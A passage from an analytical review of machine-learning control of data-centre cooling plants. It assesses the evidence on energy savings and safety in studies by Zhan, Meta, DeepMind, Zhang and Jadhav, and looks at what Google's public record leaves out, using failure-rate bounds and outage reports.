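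The largest savings are the least certain. The baseline was 14 hours over two daytime periods in May, while the tests with the software controlling all the units ran about six months later, between 30 October and 12 November. Zhan and colleagues matched the periods by server load but did not adjust for the season. The missing adjustment matters less than it would for a cooling tower, because weather affects an indoor unit mainly through the incoming water. In May, when the tests were only days apart, the savings were 14 to 18 per cent.

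A longer comparison in one room is more persuasive. The software ran four units for a fortnight in June, then the old controllers took over for a fortnight. Energy use was lower under the software at every level of server load.

The software saved energy mostly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers. To check for this, the team compared the plant before and after the software took over in each room, and found that the incoming water temperature and the speed of the chilled-water pumps stayed about the same. This suggests that the chillers were not working much harder, but their power use would have been a more direct measure.

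### What 2,000 hours without a violation can establish

Zhan and colleagues reported no cold-aisle temperatures above the 25°C limit. In the two-week comparison, the old controllers also kept temperatures below the limit. Even if violations happened at random about once every 28 days, there would be roughly a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent violations in ordinary running, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

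The team tested the software during a sharp fall and rise in the load of one server rack. A cooling unit under the software's control adjusted its fan and valve, while one under the old controller kept its fan speed constant. The paper reports no test with a failed unit or sensor, and no automatic return to the old controllers. In the early stages, units still under conventional control offered some protection, but this ended once the software ran every unit.

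To avoid abrupt changes, the system applied the average of its last five decisions, made five minutes apart, which could slow its response to a fault. If the software decided to raise a fan from 40 to 90 per cent, the fan would go to only 50 per cent at first and take 20 minutes to reach 90. This is a sensible way to reduce wear in normal running, but it is too slow for an emergency.

The software treated the temperature limit as a penalty to weigh against energy use, whereas BCOOLER applied it as a filter. Zhan and colleagues acknowledged that a penalty may not be enough to ensure safety in some conditions.

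The researchers could take more risks on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They compared their controller with six others, including Google's linear method, for six hours at each of three loads. Some of the learned controllers let the cold aisle exceed its 22°C limit, but theirs never did. The published experiments varied only the load and the software, although the test system would also have been a good place to test faults such as a stopped fan or a frozen sensor reading.

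### Meta's simulator and its pilot

An operator can avoid learning on live equipment by training the controller in a simulator. Meta (2022) said it built one because a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. The simulator reproduces the building's cooling and thermal behaviour, so engineers can safely try a controller in different weather and at different server loads.

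Meta then used a controller trained this way to set the supply fans' airflow in working data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reported average cuts of 20 per cent in supply-fan energy and 4 per cent in water use at one pilot region, across a range of weather. The 20 per cent applies only to the supply fans, not to the whole cooling system. Because fan power rises steeply with speed, running the fans about 7 per cent slower would be enough to save that much.

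This pilot tested the method in a real building, which is the test that matters most. If Meta's comparison was fair, the controller saved energy there despite any errors in the simulator. Meta later extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to its *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026).

### DeepMind's simulator

Chervonyi and colleagues built a simulator at DeepMind and compared parts of it with records from a large commercial cooling facility in the United States. They did not use a controller trained in the simulator to run a plant.

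It combines commercial software for the water flow with equations for the main machines. For the water leaving a cooling tower, for example, it uses

T_out = T_in − (T_in − T_wb) × (1 − e^(c × pump speedᵃ × fan speedᵇ))

where T_in is the temperature of the water entering the tower and T_wb is the wet-bulb temperature. The constants a, b and c come from fitting plant data, and c is negative. As the fans speed up, the exponential approaches zero and the water gets closer to the wet-bulb temperature, but it can never go below it. A neural network would have to learn that limit from examples, and might break it in weather it had never seen.

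The equations for pump power, fan power and water flow agreed well with the facility's records. The chiller equation followed the rises and falls in power, but an exact match required tuning its constants to the specific chiller. For the system as a whole, the team mostly checked that changes went in the right direction, for example that the water got colder when more chillers ran.

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested three standard learning algorithms on four simple tasks, and only one found the best policy for all four. Three of the tasks had no temperature limit, so the best policy was to cool as little as possible. Each trial lasted ten steps, or about 50 simulated minutes, which is too short to reveal slow effects. The team also defined a harder task in which the software controls every setting, but did not report results.

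### A digital twin that checks each action

A digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant, continuously updated with that plant's sensor data. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a twin both to train controllers and to check each action before it reaches the equipment. The researchers are from Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

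Under the proposal, the twin trains many controllers and stores the successful ones. While the plant runs, several stored controllers suggest actions and the twin simulates the results. If an action would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest safe one. An expert can then approve the best action, change it or choose a cautious alternative. Google's operators found a similar approval step too laborious in 2016, so an expert could probably review only unusual actions.

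Zhang and colleagues compared their digital twin with past measurements from a real data centre. Its average errors were 0.5 to 2.9 per cent, depending on the quantity, and 1.9 per cent for the total power of the cooling plant. In the twin, a controller that set only the air handlers saved 3.08 per cent compared with fixed rules. One that also set the water temperature saved 4.09 per cent. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C.

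The savings and the compliance with the limits were measured in the twin, and no controller ran the physical plant in these experiments, although the abstract describes this as validation on a real cooling system. A controller tested in the same model it was trained in can score well by exploiting the model's errors, and the test will not reveal them.

This could matter for the extra saving of about one percentage point. The controller chose colder water, which made the chillers use more power and the pumps less. The estimated net saving depends on how accurately the twin models both effects, and pump power had the largest error of the quantities checked. Errors that affect both controllers equally would cancel, so the saving may well be real, but alternating between the controllers on the actual plant for a few days would give stronger evidence.

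A twin also inherits faults from its data, because continuous updating makes it match whatever a faulty sensor reads.

### Replaying a year of records

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, used records taken every ten minutes during 2023 at the Frontier supercomputer. They trained a model to predict the power used by cooling and other supporting equipment, then counted any power above its prediction as waste. This came to about 85 MWh over the year. By replaying the year in the model with slightly warmer coolant and lower flow, they estimated that up to 96 per cent of the waste was avoidable.

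The waste Jadhav and Liu found may be mostly prediction error. They counted power above the model's prediction as waste and ignored power below it, so prediction errors would add to the total even at a perfectly run plant. The model's average error on test data was 0.026 MW. If its predictions were too high as often as too low, half of that, 0.013 MW, would be counted as waste on average. Over the 8,300 hours of records, that would come to about 108 MWh, more than the waste they found.

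The replay also kept the temperature of the returning coolant fixed when it raised the supply temperature or reduced the flow. In a real loop the servers would still give off the same heat, so the coolant would come back warmer. These estimates are useful for deciding what to try on the plant, but they are not measured savings.

### What each study reports

The table compares the research papers, including the trials in two commercial buildings. "Failures tested" means faults that the researchers introduced deliberately.

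| Study | Sites | Duration | Baseline | Limit violations | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | One live server floor | About a day for each version | A week under the existing controllers | No count published | None reported |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two live server rooms in one data centre; a small test system | Over 2,000 hours in the live rooms | Existing local controllers | None reported in the live rooms | None reported; one sharp change in load |
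| Luo and colleagues | Two live commercial cooling plants | Three months each | Tuned rules, on alternate days | About as often as the rules, in the one trial charted | None reported |
| Chervonyi and colleagues | Simulator, partly checked against one US facility | About 50 simulated minutes per trial | Known best policy for each simple task | Breaking a hard limit ended the trial | None reported; the simulator can add sensor noise and drift |
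| Zhang and colleagues | Digital twin of one data centre | Not stated | Fixed rules, run in the twin | None in the twin | None reported |
| Jadhav and Liu | Records from one supercomputer | One year of data | The model's own prediction of normal power | Model screened out settings beyond its limits | No live control |

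## What the public record leaves out about safety

In 2018 Gamble and Gao wrote that the direct-control system was "operating safely and dependably" and that its eight safeguards would "ensure the system will behave as intended at all times". They published a graph to support their claim about energy, but no measurements to support either statement about safety. Electronics Cooling wrote the same month that much of the data from Google's work "remains unpublished", and the safety data are apparently still unpublished.

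| Evidence | 2016 recommendations | 2018 direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One, unnamed | "Multiple", unnamed |
| Hours of operation | Not published | Not published |
| Constraint violations | Not published | Not published |
| Automatic failovers | Does not apply, because operators made every change | Not published |
| Rejected advice or human overrides | Not published | Not published |
| Tests with failed equipment | Not published | Not published |
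| Tests with false sensor readings | Not published | Not published |
| Tests with lost communication | Does not apply to control | Not published |
| Performance in extreme heat | Not published | Not published |
| Criteria for starting at a new site | Not published | Not published |
| Checks after retraining | Not published | Not published |
| Outside safety review | None published | None published |

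Google may have collected all of this internally, but the public record contains only a couple of anecdotes. Joe Kava, then head of Google's data centres, said that engineers already trusted the system and that there were few issues with the transition, according to ZME Science (2018). His wording suggests that there were some issues, and a description of them would be more useful than the reassurance. The tornado-watch story in Structured Cabling News is the only public account of how the software behaved in unusual weather, and it includes no temperatures.

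### Why the missing counts matter

Even a count of violations would mean little without the number of sites and hours. Six violations would be about one every two weeks if they occurred over 2,000 hours, but about one per plant every eight months if they occurred across five plants in ten months.

It also matters how large and how long each violation was, and how well the old rules kept the same plants within limits. Luo and colleagues at least charted how often both controllers stayed within their limits in the commercial buildings. Google has published no such comparison for its data centres.

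A controller can also reduce safety without breaking any limit. Suppose the limit for air entering the servers is 27°C. If the old rules kept the air at 23°C and the software keeps it at 26°C, both stay within the limit, but the margin has shrunk from four degrees to one. The hall would then reach the limit sooner after a pump failure. A histogram of temperatures under each controller would show the smaller margin, which a count of violations leaves out.

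Counts of failovers and overrides are harder to interpret. A year without a failover might mean that the software never broke a limit, or that the monitoring was too loose to detect it when it did. Frequent overrides might mean that the software was poor, that the operators were cautious, or that they took the plant out of AI control for routine maintenance. Google would need to publish the reason for each failover and override, and the temperatures that followed.

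Google has not said what criteria a new site had to meet before the system was given direct control. They might have included a minimum amount of data, a successful failover test and a trial period within tight limits. Knowing the criteria would help other operators judge how far the results apply to them. If Google began with its simplest plants, or those with the most spare cooling capacity, a good safety record there would be weaker evidence about a crowded site in a hot climate.

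Each retrained model also needs checking. Engineers could test every new model on data from the hottest days and past equipment faults, and block any that produced worse settings than its predecessor. Google has not said whether it did this, or who could reject a model.

An outside reviewer of the server-floor paper by Lazic and colleagues asked about hazards that the developers had left out. Nobody outside Google appears to have published a similar review of DeepMind's controller. The patents are no substitute, because patent examiners assess whether an invention is new, not whether a plant that uses it is safe.

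### Tests with faults and extreme heat

Operating records contain few equipment failures, so the networks can learn little about them. If a pump stops, a network trained on a working pump may still predict that a higher speed setting will bring more water. Engineers could switch off a pump during a supervised test to check whether the networks' predictions differ enough for the software to reject the setting.

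One test would feed the software a temperature reading that is frozen or a few degrees too low while an independent thermometer measured the real temperature. Another would cut the link to the cloud and time how long the plant kept following its last settings. Both would cost little compared with an outage, and the results would fill in some of the details missing from the 2018 list of safeguards.

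Extreme heat is harder to create for a test. Google's savings graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so it covers only part of one northern summer. On the hottest days most of the cooling machines are already running, so the software has fewer choices and may be less able to do harm. But the plant also has less spare capacity to recover from a mistake.

Lazic and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in their own system, saying they had not considered the further exploration that the software might need to cope with rare conditions in long-running operation.

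### What months without a failure can show

The most favourable reading of "safely" is that none of the plants had a serious failure under direct control, but Google has not said this.

Let p be the chance that a plant has a serious failure in a given month. If the months are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n plant-months is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

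(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With five plants running for ten months, n is 50 plant-months and the upper bound is about 6 per cent per plant per month. A record of that length with no failures therefore cannot rule out one failure per plant every 17 months, though the true rate could be far lower.

| Plant-months without a failure | Upper bound on the monthly rate | Equivalent for one plant | Time needed with five plants |
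|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | One failure in 17 months | 10 months |
| 360 | 0.83% | One failure in 10 years | 6 years |
| 3,600 | 0.083% | One failure in 100 years | 60 years |

Even these bounds are too low, because plant-months are not fully independent. A bug in the shared cloud software could affect all five plants on the same day. For that kind of fault, ten months at five plants is closer to 10 independent months than to 50, and with 10 the bound rises to about 26 per cent a month. For failures that happen only in a severe heatwave, the relevant unit is the heatwave. If the plants had been through just one, a clean record would be almost no evidence that they would get through the next one safely.

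The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Retraining and the wider operating range that Gamble and Gao planned can both change it.

Outsiders can count only the failures that become public. If half of all serious failures become public, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and if one in ten does, it rises to 30/n. A failover that works as designed might never become public, because customers wouldn't notice it.

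Deliberate tests can provide evidence about the fallback much faster than waiting for faults. If each of the five plants needed a failover twice a year, there would be about eight in ten months. Even if all eight worked, the results would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent. Engineers could run 60 planned failovers in a few weeks, and if all of them worked, that upper limit would fall to about 5 per cent for the kinds of fault they tested.

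### Google's reports on cooling failures

Google does publish detailed accounts of some failures, such as Google Cloud's official report on the London outage of July 2022, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). Engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 14:33 London time on 19 July. About an hour and a half later, Google began shutting down some low-priority computing jobs to reduce the heat. At 18:05 engineers powered down the data centre, and the cooling was working again at 22:13.

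Google did not say why the redundant cooling systems failed, as the technology news site Computing pointed out. In its report, Google promised a detailed analysis of the failure and an audit of cooling equipment and standards across Google Cloud's data centres.

Google's explanation of the London outage does not mention the control system, learned or otherwise. Google has never listed the sites under direct control, so it is unclear whether the London plant was one of them. The outage is therefore not evidence against DeepMind's controller or evidence that it copes well with extreme heat.

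A second cooling failure, in the Netherlands on 15 July 2026, did involve a controller. According to Google Cloud (2026), a three-millisecond voltage drop knocked a chiller's controller offline at a data centre run by another company. The controller then failed to signal the water pumps to restart. The chiller still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. The backup was unavailable because of construction work.

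Some storage systems shut themselves down 68 minutes after the fault, and the hall reached 44°C after about two hours. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control. They also gave the chiller controllers a temporary battery supply.

The report does not mention a learned controller, and there is no reason to think one was involved. The incident is still relevant because DeepMind's design relies on local equipment like this to apply settings and take over when the software fails. If the local controls fail, switching from AI to rule-based control does not restart the pumps.

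Google's report on a power failure in London on 20 October 2026 goes into more detail about control logic. The site had two supply lines, one of which staff had disconnected for repairs. When the other line failed, the backup generators failed to start because sensors still detected voltage on the supply side of the disconnected line, and the control software wrongly registered the site as having power (Google Cloud, 2026). The standby controller did not help because it used the same logic and sensors.

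Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely, but the control software blocked the transfer because of the same false indication. The batteries lasted only about five minutes. Staff restored the supply from a standby line about an hour after the failure.

This was not a cooling failure, and the report attributes it to misconfigured programmed logic, not machine learning. But it shows two weaknesses that could affect any automated plant: redundant controllers can share an error, and an operator's command can fail because it depends on the software that has gone wrong. Engineers can test Gamble and Gao's claim that "human override is always available" by giving the software false readings and then trying to take control.

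Google Cloud also listed its corrective tests with dates, including full generator transfers, a review of the control code for multiple failures, and checks at other sites with similar equipment. Staff were to practise the new emergency procedure twice per shift. A comparable list for the cooling controller would resolve several questions left open in 2018.

These incidents also show that conventional controls fail. A fair evaluation would compare the learned controller's failure rate with that of the rules it replaces, but Google has published neither rate.

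The status page covers disruptions to Google Cloud services, so it is an incomplete record of cooling faults. If a hall ran too hot for an hour without affecting customers, the page would probably not list it. A major Cloud outage caused by the learned controller would be harder to keep out of public view. None of these three reports describes such an outage, which is weak evidence in the controller's favour.

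### The case for keeping the records private

Google built the controller for its own plants, and its staff could examine the code and operating logs before deciding to use it. Nobody outside the company had to approve the system based only on a blog post. Google had no apparent duty to publish its tests, and publishing details of the system's limits and fallback procedures could help an attacker.

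The company also had strong commercial reasons to be careful. At a typical Google site, the saving from the 2016 test would have been around 1.6 per cent of the whole building's energy use, and a single long outage could cost more than the energy saved was worth. Layered fallbacks could keep a bad prediction from causing an outage. Google also accepted smaller savings in return for a narrower operating range, which suggests that it took reliability seriously.

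These are good reasons to believe that Google took safety seriously, but weaker reasons to believe that it correctly estimated the risk of rare failures. Energy savings show up every month, while a failure expected once in 20 years may not occur before the people who approved the system have moved on. Security does not explain the absence of basic counts, because Google could have published the number of plant-months, failovers and overrides without revealing any limits.

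Privacy is also harder to justify once Google offers the system as an example to others. Evans and Gao suggested using the method to improve power plants, semiconductor factories and other manufacturing, and promised a publication to help other operators. Gamble and Gao saw potential in "other industrial settings". An engineer in one of those industries cannot inspect Google's logs and may not have Google's spare equipment or its ability to move computing work to another site.

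*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers rarely use real-world systems, and mainly do so in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Research on electricity grid control relies mostly on simulation, partly because real trials could be dangerous.

Su and colleagues explained that limits on a controller's own actions are easy to enforce, but that keeping the resulting state of the grid safe is much harder. Most grid limits apply at every instant, whereas a cooling plant can often tolerate slightly warm water for a few minutes. A good record in cooling would therefore not show that the same method was safe on a grid. The review adds that a method that satisfies its constraints in theory may still break them in practice, because simulations differ from real systems.

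Google's silence about safety is reasonable for a company that runs its own plants, but it leaves other industries without the evidence they would need to follow its example.

### How later writers describe the results

Some early accounts reported Google's claim faithfully. The World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016), for example, attributed the figure to Google and kept the qualification "as much as 40%".

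By 2018, descriptions of the AI's control had become less careful. Electronics Cooling wrote that Google was letting DeepMind "fully control its data centers", although the software adjusted only the cooling, within limits that operators set. ZME Science wrote that Google had "completely assigned control" to the AI. It also attributed the earlier savings to an AI that learned by trying different cooling configurations. Evans and Gao had instead described networks trained on historical data.

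Academic papers can also introduce errors. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 simulation study of the Frontier supercomputer, cites the 40 per cent reduction and states that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim for its "lack of peer review and reproducibility".

In their paper's introduction, Lazic and colleagues accept that DeepMind had "demonstrated that it is possible" to improve PUE with machine learning. They cite Gao's 2014 white paper for this, not the 2016 announcement, and do not discuss the 40 per cent figure. They also thank Daniel Fuenffinger, apparently the same operator who praised the direct-control system in Google's 2018 announcement.

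The criticism is fair, but attributing it to Lazic and colleagues makes it look as though another team at Google had examined the claim and found it inadequate.

The same 2026 study credits Lazic and colleagues with "a rigorously documented 17.9% cost reduction" at Google's data centres. That figure matches the fall in their cost function during a one-day test. The function does not measure money, and the test's monetary saving was 6 per cent.

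*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classified 28 control studies, of which 18 used only simulation and 5 reached physical hardware or a working facility. It found no published attempt to re-test the field's headline results on shared benchmarks. It also reports that several reviews now treat learned control as an established approach, and such repetition can make a result seem better established than it is.

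The counts are approximate because the authors classified papers from their abstracts and no second person checked the coding, but a few misclassified papers would not close the gap between 18 and 5. Each search also returned at most ten papers, so the sample may not represent the whole field.
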